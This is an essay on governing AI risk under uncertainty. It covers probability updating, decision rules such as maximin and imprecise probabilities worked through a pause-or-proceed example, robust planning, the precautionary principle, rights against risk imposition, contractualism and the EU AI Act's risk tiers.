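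Suppose one view of AI implies a 60% chance of a particular event by 2035, another implies 10%, and you start out trusting them equally. If the event happens, your credence in the first view should rise to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. If it doesn't, your credence should fall to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. Several such events could change how much weight each view deserves, though a single one would not prove either.

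The test only works if people with rival views make different predictions, and on this question they apparently don't. Superforecasters, who in 2022 gave much lower odds of extinction than the experts did, put the probability of the smaller disaster at 70%, slightly above the experts' figure. The forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks or AI introducing errors into critical infrastructure. Someone could expect many such disasters and still think it almost impossible for AI to kill everyone. A large one might even make extinction less likely by frightening governments into taking better precautions.

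Researchers have therefore looked for events that would divide the two camps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Their median-like group forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%. The project asked them to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 such questions. They rated each question by how much its answer would be expected to shift a person's estimate of the risk of extinction, taking into account both the size of the shift and the likelihood of that answer. An event that would persuade every sceptic is a poor test if the sceptics are right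 that it almost certainly won't happen.

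## Deciding without a single probability

Forecasters may disagree for decades about whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is nearer 0.4% or 10%, and governments have to decide what to do in the meantime. Decision theorists have rules for choosing under deep uncertainty, when nobody can justify a single probability. These rules still compare options by their outcomes, but use a range of probabilities or none at all.

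### Four rules and one decision

Suppose a government has to decide whether to let a company proceed with a powerful new AI system or make it pause for some years. The system is either safe or dangerous, and nobody can yet tell which. The government values the outcomes like this:

| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1,000 |
| Pause | 40 | 0 |

Pausing is worth only 40 if the system is safe, because people get the benefits late. It is worth 0 if the system is dangerous, because researchers find the fault in time. If p is the probability of danger, the expected values are:

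- proceed: 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p
- pause: 40(1 − p) = 40 − 40p

The two options have equal expected value when p is about 5.7%, and below that the government does better by proceeding. If its advisers agree only that p lies between 0.4% and 10%, it could use the midpoint, 5.2%, at which proceeding has the higher expected value (42.8 against 37.9). But the advisers have no evidence for the midpoint in particular, and a figure half a percentage point higher would reverse the decision.

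The maximin rule is to choose the option with the best worst outcome. The worst outcome is −1,000 for proceeding and 0 for pausing, so under this rule the government should pause. Maximin needs no probabilities, but it ignores most of the benefits. If safe AI were worth a million instead of 100, the rule would still favour pausing.

Minimax regret takes missed benefits into account. An option's regret is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome available in the same circumstances. If the AI is dangerous, a government that proceeds gets −1,000 when it could have had 0, so its regret is 1,000. If the AI is safe, a government that pauses has a regret of 60. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, so the government should again pause. If safe AI were worth 2,000, the regret of pausing would rise to 1,960, and the government should proceed under this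 rule.

A fourth rule uses imprecise probabilities, meaning a set or range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts with a puzzle about two urns, each holding 100 balls that are red or black. Urn A has 50 of each, and nobody knows the mix in urn B. People tend to prefer a bet on urn A, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single credence explains this, because anyone who thinks black is less than 50% likely in urn B should prefer urn B when betting on red.

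Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people know too little about urn B to form one probability, so they consider several and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility:

value of an option = the lowest EUₚ for any p in the set

If urn B might hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls and each dollar counts equally, a $100 bet on either colour is worth $30 by this rule, while the same bet on urn A is worth $50.

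The rule violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, and the urns show why someone might accept that. A person who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B has exactly a 50% chance of winning, whatever the mix. Each bet alone is worth $30, but tossing the coin to choose between them is worth $50, because each bet hedges the other. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore weaken the axiom. They require a preference between two options to stay the same when both are mixed with a third only when the third has the same value whatever happens, and so cannot hedge either of them. They prove that anyone who satisfies this weaker axiom, never objects to hedging and meets some more familiar conditions chooses as if maximising the lowest expected utility over a set of probabilities.

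For the government, proceeding and pausing both have their lowest expected value at p = 10%, where proceeding is worth −10 and pausing is worth 36. This rule therefore also favours pausing.

These rules are not always so cautious. If the government measures regret in expected values across its range of probabilities, pausing can be worse than proceeding by as much as 55.8 (at 0.4%), while proceeding can be worse than pausing by at most 46 (at 10%), so it should proceed. Some rules do not settle the choice. E-admissibility, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, permits any option that has the highest expected utility for at least one probability in the set. The government may then proceed, which is best at 1%, or pause, which is best at 8%.

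Maximin expected utility can also lead someone to miss a sure gain when choices come one after another. Suppose a board member's credence in a hidden fault ranges from 0.2 to 0.4. A bet that pays $1 if there is a fault is worth 20 cents at worst, so the board member refuses it at 30 cents. A bet that pays $1 if there is no fault is worth 60 cents at worst, so the board member refuses it at 65 cents. Together the bets would have cost 95 cents and paid $1 for certain.

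### If a rival builds it anyway

Now suppose a rival country will build the same system if the government pauses. Pausing then also leads to an outcome of −1,000 if the AI is dangerous.

| Rule | Proceed, no rival | Pause, no rival | Proceed, with rival | Pause, with rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 5.2% | 42.8 | 37.9 | 42.8 | −14.1 |
| Maximin (worst outcome) | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
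| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 1,000 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Maximin expected utility | −10 | 36 | −10 | −64 |

There is no longer a case for pausing, because proceeding is now better if the AI is safe and no worse if it is dangerous. Proceeding is the better choice under every rule except maximin, under which the two options tie. The cautious answers in the first version depended on the assumption that a pause prevents the disaster, as well as on the choice of rule.

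In practice the rival might or might not build the system. If it does so with probability q, the lowest expected value of pausing is 36 − 100q, which beats −10 only if q is below 46%. Maximin gives a tie if there is any chance the rival will build the system. Minimax regret still favours pausing, because the government would regret having proceeded if the rival held back.

### Looking for a better option

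Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision-making, which focuses more on improving the options than on choosing a decision rule. Analysts simulate each plan in many plausible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and redesign it. A robust plan does well compared with the alternatives across many futures, even if it is the best plan in only a few of them. Such plans are usually adaptive, combining early steps with signposts to watch and responses prepared in advance.

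Suppose the government's analysts propose a staged release, in which the company serves a few customers at first and shuts the system down at signs of trouble. This option is worth 80 if the AI is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, so its expected value is 80 − 180p, the highest of the three options when p is between 2.2% and 28.6%. Across the advisers' range, its expected value is never more than 16 below that of the best option, while pausing can fall 56 below and proceeding 72. Advisers who put the probability of danger at 3% and 10% could both support a staged release if they also agreed that monitors can catch a dangerous system early. METR doubts that Anthropic's monitoring can do this. If the monitors failed, a staged release of a dangerous system would lose the full 1,000.

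Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, adapt the method to decide what governments should be able to do in an emergency. They point out that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not anticipate a virus like Covid-19 that spreads without symptoms. They collected scenarios of cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control and concentration of power, rather than ranking AI dangers by likelihood. Within each of these four classes, they varied three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, which gave eight combinations. They then rated each government capability on whether it would help in each scenario, what side effects it would have and whether anything could replace it.

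Under most of the decision rules the team tried, the top capabilities were mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. A government could therefore start on these before agreeing on its attitude to risk. The exception was a rule that counts only capabilities that stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, and containing a deployed system in 32%. These results only illustrate the method, because the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, mostly by its own judgment.

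*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also recommends investments that are useful across scenarios, such as technical expertise in government and the capacity to monitor AI. But it warns that many of these preparations may not be ready in time if AI reaches human level within the next few years.

### The precautionary principle

Weak versions of the precautionary principle permit action before the evidence is complete. The Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, says in effect that governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Strong versions require regulators to stop an activity that might cause serious harm until its promoters show that it is safe. The philosopher Hans Jonas's rule that the bad prognosis should take priority over the good one belongs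 to the same tradition.

The weak principle is hard to dispute, but it doesn't tell the government whether to pause. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong principle doesn't either, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of serious harm, and so the principle forbids them all. A pause, for example, might delay a cure for a common cancer or give a hostile country the lead in weapons. He thinks the strong principle seems helpful only because people notice some risks, often new and vivid ones, and overlook others.

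Philosophers have replied by narrowing the precautionary principle. Daniel Steel requires it to be consistent, so a version that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it. Regulators can meet this condition by demanding the same standard of evidence for the dangers of pausing and of proceeding. If only the dangers of proceeding meet the standard, the principle gives an answer. In the case of the rival, the dangers of both might meet it, and the principle would then rule out both options.

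Stephen Gardiner limits precaution to cases where it is reasonable to use maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. He takes his conditions for this from the political philosopher John Rawls. They are that nobody has reliable probabilities, that people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and that the other options could end in ways nobody could accept. The second condition is doubtful for AI. A healthy 30-year-old might care little about getting the benefits of AI a decade early, but a patient whom AI could save would care a great deal.

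Sunstein also accepts maximin for some potential catastrophes to which regulators cannot assign probabilities. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that AI is such a case. He was responding to Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that the state should not restrict people because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson thinks a great many existing laws would fail this test, and that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification based on rough estimates.

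### Kolt on rare disasters

In *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), the legal scholar Noam Kolt seeks an approach between precaution and ordinary cost-benefit analysis. "Black swan" is the writer Nassim Taleb's term for an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt's examples include the failure of AI systems that run critical infrastructure and the slow manipulation of public debate by chatbots with millions of users. He thinks companies will not prevent such events on their own, because little of the harm would fall on them.

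Kolt rejects precaution in the sense of safety at any price, because it ignores what people lose by not using a technology. Regulation can also backfire, as when some pandemic lockdowns reduced access to healthcare. He proposes five principles instead. Regulators should:

- aim to anticipate large-scale harms
- use a varied portfolio of measures, so that one failure does not defeat them all
- choose measures that still work as AI spreads
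- keep testing new measures
- give extra weight to the worst outcomes when they compare costs and benefits

The second and fourth principles suit deep uncertainty because regulators can follow them without knowing which disaster is coming. Kolt suggests, for example, that regulators pay the public to find flaws in high-risk systems, offer different groups different rewards to see which works best, and then plant flaws to check whether anyone spots them.

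The fifth principle depends on how much extra weight regulators give, and Kolt names no figure. In the government's original decision, if the probability of danger is 5.2%, multiplying the −1,000 by 1.1 is enough to favour pausing. If the probability is 0.4%, the multiplier has to be about 15. Regulators who follow this principle therefore still need a rough probability.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to favour robust measures, which remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warn that a compromise between the views of worried experts and sceptics may not work. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and create single points of failure. Releasing models openly would spread power,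 but might let a superintelligence loose.

They recommend resilience, which means acting now to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong later. Many of their proposals would help whatever happens to AI, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, a free press and more technical expertise in government. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds examples from biology and computer security. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to build a biological weapon, whether or not the attacker used a chatbot. Programs that far outpace people at finding software flaws have been freely available for years, and have mainly become tools for defenders.

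Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some resilience measures, including open model releases and competition between developers, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. These measures are not robust by Narayanan and Kapoor's own definition, and recommending them makes sense only if an uncontrollable superintelligence is unlikely, at least for now.

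Resilience also depends on people surviving the harm. Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that no regulator can prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and prefers redress and insurance to risk management. Compensation is a sensible response to a chatbot's bad financial advice, but nobody could pay or receive it after human extinction. Insurers also struggle with smaller disasters that strike most of their customers at once.

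### Lazar's technological horizon and scenario planning

The philosopher Seth Lazar wants ethicists to compare features of AI systems instead of predicting the whole future, an approach he calls anticipatory ethics. In his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he limits it to a "technological horizon", the possible worlds we can understand reasonably well from what we know about present AI and institutions. Ethicists assume a plausible extension of today's systems, place it in roughly today's society, and look for particular hazards and opportunities that designers could still influence.

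Lazar's main example is an AI agent that carries out long tasks for its user. A few technology companies already have great power over the people who use their platforms, and they will probably gain more if they also supply the agents. This is a hazard rather than a forecast, because other forces could outweigh it, or people could build agents that answer to their users.

Lazar cites discrimination by machine learning as a success for anticipatory ethics. Researchers warned early that careless use would disadvantage minorities, and Lazar believes the harm has been smaller than their work led people to expect, because developers and others acted on the warnings. He may be right, but the harm would also have been small if the researchers had exaggerated the danger, so it is hard to tell whether the warnings prevented harm or overstated it.

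Lazar suspects that even transformative AI, which would rapidly change nearly every part of society, is within the horizon. He expects it to resemble current systems and to come from the companies that now lead the field. His method keeps society roughly fixed while varying the technology, so it is harder to apply to transformative AI. He concedes that holding everything else constant would be the greater mistake in this case, and suggests tracing, step by step, how AI could change society.

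Scenario planners allow for changes in society from the start. They write several consistent stories about the future and test a plan against each, usually without ranking the stories by likelihood. Harford took his story of the mainframe maker from Kees van der Heijden's *Scenarios* (1996), a classic of the field. A story about a world full of laptops would have served the company better than its forecast. Scenarios can include a war, a recession or a change of government that Lazar's method would leave out. But when many things change at once, it is harder to tell which feature of an AI system caused the trouble, and so what its designers should do differently.

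Planners can also use scenarios for rehearsal. Rich Girven describes 52 runs of a two-hour exercise in which policymakers, researchers and business leaders face one of nine crises involving artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's). The aim is to find out what decisions people would have to make and what powers they would need. Watching officials hesitate over how to respond to a rogue AI can reveal a gap in the law, even if nobody knows how likely a rogue AI is.

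### Where probabilities come back

All these methods require someone to decide which possibilities to consider. Suppose a critic of the pause says that it might lead to a secret military project and a war worth −2,000. If that outcome is included, maximin favours proceeding. A supporter of the pause can reply with a worse disaster that might follow from proceeding, and the two can continue like this until someone dismisses a story as too far-fetched, which is a judgment about probability. Gardiner restricts precaution to realistic threats, Tokson requires a "nontrivial risk" of catastrophe, and Lazar justifies his interest in transformative AI by a "non-trivial prospect" that it will arrive within a decade.

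A range of probabilities has the same difficulty at its endpoints. In the government's original decision, maximin expected utility gives the same answer as expected value calculated at the top of the range. If the range ends at 5%, proceeding has the higher expected utility, 45 to 38, and if it ends at 6%, pausing does, 37.6 to 34. So advisers who could not agree on a probability still have to agree on the highest one worth taking seriously.

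Probabilities can also be hidden in the other figures. The −100 for a staged release might be an average of two outcomes, if monitors prevent all the damage nine times in ten and otherwise miss the danger. Mengesha and colleagues don't weight their scenarios, but they rank capabilities by the share of scenarios in which each one helps, so every scenario counts equally. If they split one cyberattack scenario into four versions, the capabilities that help against it would rise in the ranking. They acknowledge that the choice of scenarios matters, and mention that 12 of 15 scenarios once used for American emergency planning involved terrorism. Creating scenarios by varying a fixed set of features makes the selection more open, though someone still has to choose the features.

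Tokson defends maximin on the grounds that nobody can quantify the danger well, but he also says forecasters can estimate the chance of extinction by multiplying the probabilities that superintelligent AI arrives, that it is misaligned and that it displaces us. They would base these estimates on evidence such as past AI failures and extinctions caused by invasive species. The two positions are compatible if the final estimate is good enough to show that the risk is not trivial but too rough for cost-benefit analysis. Narayanan and Kapoor would deny that it can show even that the risk is not trivial.

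Deciding that a danger deserves attention takes much less precision than choosing between 1% and 10%. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks assessed as less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. The superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, which is about 1 in 20,000 a year if spread evenly over the period. Even this relatively low estimate is above the cutoff, though the assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away.

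The government's options then determine how precise its probability estimate must be. If it can arrange a staged release with good monitoring, it needs to know only that the probability of danger is between about 2% and 29%. If it can only proceed or pause, the break-even point of 5.7% is well inside its advisers' range, so they still disagree about whether the probability is above or below it.

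## Rights, consent and the fair distribution of risk

Suppose the government's advisers agreed that the new AI system had a 3% chance of being dangerous. Proceeding would then have the higher expected value, 67 against 38.8. The advisers could still disagree about whether a company may expose a whole population to that risk without the population's consent, especially if the company's owners take most of the gains. Many philosophers and lawyers think we should settle who may expose whom to danger before asking how large the total danger is.

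Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, distinguishes the noun "risk" from the verb "to risk". Supporters of nuclear power tend to talk about how small the risks are, while opponents object to risking a disaster at all. Probability and severity leave out much of what matters about the act of risking, such as whether someone who risks a life to make a fortune is risking their own or a stranger's.

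Ordinary risk analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a large enough benefit to some people can justify any danger to others. Hansson imagines a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the country outweigh the total damage to health. The neighbours suffer all the damage and get only a small share of the benefits.

### Hansson's right against risk

Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to danger by others. The right is defeasible, meaning that good enough reasons can override it. Otherwise it would forbid driving, surgery and even heating a house with coal, which slightly endangers the neighbours' health.

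One way to permit driving is to say that the right lapses when the probability of harm is low enough. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that traditional theories of rights set no minimum size for a harm, since they treat even the theft of a pin as a violation, and they seem to have no basis for setting a minimum probability either. Hansson accepts that a small chance of grave harm may differ morally from the certainty of a slight one, but he finds no basis in the idea of a right for choosing the cutoff.

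Consent works better for medicine than for driving. A surgeon can explain an operation to a patient, who can refuse it, but a driver cannot ask every pedestrian in the city for permission. If each pedestrian had a veto, people would constantly block one another's plans. Some philosophers appeal instead to what everyone would agree to under fair conditions. But someone who follows maximin would reject terms that an expected-value maximiser would accept, so the two would first have to agree on a decision rule.

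Hansson looks instead for conditions that override the right. He starts with a simple rule and corrects it until it gives plausible answers:

1. Someone may expose a person to a risk if the benefits to anyone outweigh it. This permits the Swedish factory.
2. The benefits must go to the person exposed. This permits most medical treatment, but it forbids strangers to drive past your house.
3. Alternatively, several people may run the same risk under an arrangement that benefits each of them. Drivers can then endanger one another, but people cannot trade different risks, as when you live beside a factory that supplies me and I live beside one that supplies you.
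4. The risk must belong to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. This permits such trades, but it also permits a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society.
5. The system must also be equitable, so that the exposed person gets a fair share of its advantages.

Suppose the hospital's diagnostic program looks for skin cancer. Each year it would save 12 lives among 900 patients with light skin but lead to 2 more deaths among 100 patients with dark skin, because its designers had too few photographs of dark skin. The program would save 10 lives overall, so a risk analyst would recommend it for everyone. Hansson's last rule counts against using it on the 100 patients, who bear the losses and get none of the gains. The hospital could use it for the other 900 and have doctors keep examining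 the 100.

Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and it needs an account of what makes a system equitable. It also needs probabilities, because nobody can tell whether a system works to a person's advantage without estimating its dangers and benefits for that person. But under the rule, the hospital has to justify the risk to each patient and can't rely on a good average outcome.

Other philosophers have tried to reconcile a right against risk with ordinary life. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, balances it with a right to act. People may not expose others to relevant harm without sufficient reason, but they may, within limits, do things that carry some risk for others. A general ban on careful driving, for example, would presumably restrict people's freedom too much. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, instead revises the idea of risk by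 separating how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. If a careful driver's brakes suddenly fail, the crash is an abnormal event that calls for an explanation, so a right against risk in this sense need not forbid careful driving.

In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) doubts that contractualists can avoid adding up harms and benefits. She argues that many principles meant to avoid this still do it under another name. The rest, she argues, work only in a few odd cases and would forbid all action if people applied them to everyday risks.

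### Whether to discount a harm before it happens

Fried's main target is contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon. According to contractualists, an act is right if it follows a principle that no one could reasonably reject. They compare the strongest complaint any individual would have under each principle, and they do not add complaints together. If we can either save Ann's life or spare any number of other people a mild headache, we must save Ann, because nobody else's complaint is nearly as strong as hers.

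Contractualists disagree about how strong a complaint is when the harm is only possible. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, discusses Johann Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

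Ex ante contractualists, including Frick, assess complaints before anyone knows who will suffer, and discount each harm by its improbability. Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg, so each can expect 8. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so each can expect 9.99. On this view we should choose the second, and we can tell every family that we did what was best for their child. Ex post contractualists assess the complaints people will have afterwards. About a thousand children will die of the virus if we choose the second vaccine, and each of them has a far stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so ex post contractualists think we should choose the first.

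Rüger finds Frick's argument seductive but rejects it because of another case. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose between two options. He will either shoot at Zeta, whose box is made of ordinary glass, and kill her, or shoot at the other 25, whose thicker boxes will save their lives but leave them disfigured, with a well-being of 9.5 instead of 10. Contractualists of both kinds would save Zeta. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so that any of the hostages might be in the weak one. Each hostage's expected well-being is:

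- if the villain shoots at the weak box: (25/26) × 10 ≈ 9.62
- if the villain shoots at the others: (25/26) × 9.5 + (1/26) × 10 ≈ 9.52

Once the glass is painted, ex ante contractualists would have to let the villain kill the person in the weak box. Rüger sees no reason why painting the glass should make this acceptable. AI developers are usually in a similar position, because they can rarely name the people a fault will hurt. If a person's complaint is weaker because harm to them is improbable, a developer can justify a good deal of harm simply because nobody knows who the victims will be.

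Ex post contractualism has the opposite problem of forbidding too much. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury from falling aircraft parts, so about ten will be injured. One of them is Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm. His complaint outweighs any passenger's complaint about having to travel more slowly, so ex post contractualism seems to ban flying. Endörfer limits this reasoning to foreseeable harms, meaning harms that someone will almost certainly suffer. He suggests that a harm is foreseeable when each of n people has a chance of about 1/n of suffering it. If the risks are independent, however, the chance that anyone is hurt is then only about 63%, compared with more than 99.99% in Jeb's case.

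Endörfer thinks flying should be permitted on condition that the injured receive compensation. He argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why the compensation should go entirely to injured people like Jeb rather than being divided among everyone at risk. Suppose $1 million would compensate someone for a lost arm. A one-in-a-million chance of losing an arm then calls for only $1. Paying $1 to each of the ten million people at risk costs as much as paying $1 million to each of ten victims, but Jeb would get only $1 for his lost arm. Ex ante contractualists could reply that Jeb would sensibly have preferred insurance to the dollar. Rahul Kumar, who defends the ex ante view, also makes compensation for the injured a condition of allowing air travel.

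Compensation is only a partial answer, because some victims die and others cannot prove what caused their harm. Hansson describes a chemical that raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1% to 1.5%. About 15 of them fall ill, five because of the chemical, and nobody can tell which five. Hiring software can create the same problem. If a biased program rejects 650 of 1,000 women and a fair one would have rejected 600, the bias has denied 50 women a job opportunity, but none of the 650 can show from these figures that she is one of them.

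### Depending on other people's decisions

Some people object to even a small risk because they have no say in it. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tires of self-driving cars that Google was testing there, threw rocks at them and waved guns. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, use these trials to argue that exposing people to risk can be a way of dominating them. They draw on republican political theory, in which a person is unfree when someone else has arbitrary power over them, even if the power is never misused. Power is arbitrary when no effective rules or procedures limit it.

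Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) build on this idea to define ethical risk in AI as the possibility that someone connected with an AI system will fail in a responsibility to someone else. To identify who is exposed to it, they ask who decides about a danger, who benefits and who might get hurt. A robotaxi's passengers depend on the company's decisions, but they chose the ride and the company has to answer to them. Pedestrians and other drivers depend on the same decisions without having chosen to. They cannot keep the cars off their streets, short of campaigning for a ban, and little besides traffic law limits what the company may do.

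The arrangement can also favour people who depend on someone else. Microsoft promised to pay the legal costs of customers whose work with some of its AI tools infringed copyright. The company decided how to build the tools and took on part of the risk, which benefited its customers. Having to pay for its mistakes also gives a company more reason to avoid them.

This account explains why a good safety record may not satisfy the residents of Chandler. Even if robotaxis halved road deaths, their operator could still change the cars' behaviour without asking anyone. But the residents cannot use the account to decide how much danger to accept. A town whose elected council supervised every robotaxi might escape domination and still have more deaths.

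Douglas and colleagues also suggest that a developer's ethical responsibilities can keep dependence from becoming domination. That seems too generous to developers unless someone else can enforce those responsibilities. A robotaxi company's duty to explain a crash to pedestrians limits its power over them only if the company loses something by refusing.

### Kaminski on calling harms risks

Most new laws on AI treat its harms as risks. Kaminski argues that one consequence of this choice is that regulators start by assuming that people will use the technology, then try to fix it. The legal scholar Jessica Eaglin calls this attitude "techno-correctionist". A regulator who asks how to make a sentencing algorithm less biased may never ask whether courts should use one.

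Risk regulation also favours harms that people can count. Kaminski contrasts limiting a toxic chemical, which regulators can measure, with telling a developer to make a system fair. Regulators can count cases of identity theft but not injuries to dignity, though both are privacy harms. An agency that ignores whatever it cannot count may also miss disasters. According to one scholar she cites, the US nuclear regulator refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk.

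Another consequence is that political decisions can look technical. American regulators chose a factor of one hundred to convert the results of animal studies into safe levels for people. The number looked scientific but partly reflected a decision about how cautious to be. Wendy Wagner, another legal scholar, calls this the "science charade". It makes such decisions harder for voters and their representatives to notice and challenge.

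Risk regulation is meant to prevent harm, but when it fails, it often leaves injured people without compensation. A lawsuit can give them money and some respect, and it also shows regulators what went wrong. Without lawsuits, regulators may rely more on the companies they oversee to tell them when rules need changing, which gives those companies too much influence.

Kaminski does not want to abandon risk regulation, partly because other kinds of law also fit AI's harms poorly. She wants lawmakers to use more of its tools, and to consider adding individual rights and liability. They would also have to decide which kind of risk regulation they want, since she finds at least four models in use:

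| Model | What it is for | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative assessment | Measuring harms and weighing them against benefits | US agencies, from the 1960s to the 1980s |
| Democratic oversight | Telling the public about dangers before a project begins | The US National Environmental Policy Act |
| Allocation by risk | Directing regulators' attention to the most dangerous firms or activities | Britain's Hampton Report of 2005 |
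| Enterprise risk management | Helping companies find and reduce their own risks continually | Corporate practice and NIST's guidance |

These models can conflict. A company's engineers may write more frankly about a product's faults if only their managers will read the report, but then the public learns nothing. An assessment that officials publish before a project starts can provoke a useful public debate, but nobody can repeat that debate after every software update.

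The conflict is easy to miss because several models use a tool called an impact assessment. In American environmental law, it is a document published to invite objections. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, a company assesses its own riskier uses of data, remains answerable to a regulator and need not publish the result. In enterprise risk management, the assessment is an internal document that the company keeps updating. A campaigner and a company can therefore both support "impact assessments" and want nearly opposite things. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2022, proposed a compromise in which companies would keep their full assessments private and a federal agency would publish an annual report and a database of selected findings.

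### The EU AI Act as a test

Kaminski was writing about a draft of the EU's AI Act, and the final version addresses some of her complaints better than others. In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) describes the Act's four tiers as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. The Act bans uses in the first tier, lists the high-risk uses that make up the second, and requires only some transparency in the third and nothing in the fourth.

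The bans show that the Act does not always assume a technology will be used. Nobody may use AI for social scoring or build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The police may not identify people in public by their faces in real time, except to find a missing person, prevent a terrorist attack or identify a suspect in a serious crime. These exceptions are so broad that a city could still install the cameras and software, and people who pass them every day would have to trust the police to follow the rules.

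High-risk uses under the EU's AI Act include education, recruitment, essential services, law enforcement and border control. Before selling such a system, a provider has to identify its risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate and reduce them, and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission expects private standards bodies to work out much of the detail, so engineers and company representatives will help decide how much unfairness is acceptable. The draft Act required tests against "probabilistic thresholds", a phrase the final version keeps, and Kaminski wondered how anyone could apply that requirement to dignity or autonomy.

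Some users of high-risk systems must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use the system. These users are public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They have to describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, how those people might be harmed, how humans will supervise the system, and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They report the results to a regulator.

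A welfare office that follows these steps has to consider claimants as well as its own budget. But it does not need their consent, and the Act does not require it to publish the full assessment. Someone wronged by the system can complain to a regulator and, in some cases, demand an explanation of the decision. People can sue under other laws, but the Act itself gives them no right to compensation, so Kaminski's last objection still largely applies.

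### Whether rights come in degrees

Critics of the Act also say that lawmakers cannot grade violations of rights by probability. If a welfare program cuts off one claimant in a thousand without a hearing, it has completely violated that person's right to a hearing, even though it has respected the rights of the other 999. Fry adds that some uses of AI involve deep uncertainty, so nobody could calculate the probability.

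Defenders of the Act can reply that courts routinely grade interferences with rights. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a government may limit most rights by law if the limit serves a legitimate aim, is necessary and proportionate, and leaves the essence of the right intact. Judges therefore weigh the seriousness of an interference against what it achieves, and ask whether a milder measure would have worked. Courts sometimes consider likelihood too. The European Court of Human Rights forbids states to deport anyone to a country where they face a "real risk" of torture. The judges have to estimate the danger, but once they find that the risk is real, no benefit to the state can outweigh it.

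In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) show how a company might do some of this grading itself. They add likelihood to the criteria in UN principles for business, which are how severe a harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can remedy it. They tried the method on articles that five language models wrote about Donald Trump's false claim that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. A model could threaten readers' right to information by repeating the claim uncritically, leaving it out or denying it without evidence. They used the rate of such failures to estimate their likelihood. Even a low rate can matter if a model is widely used, since a model that fails in one article in a thousand will produce about a thousand bad articles if it writes a million.

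Such grades help a newspaper decide which fault to fix first, but they don't justify leaving the others unfixed. A Haitian family defamed by an article can still demand a correction, even if the model's error rate is very low.

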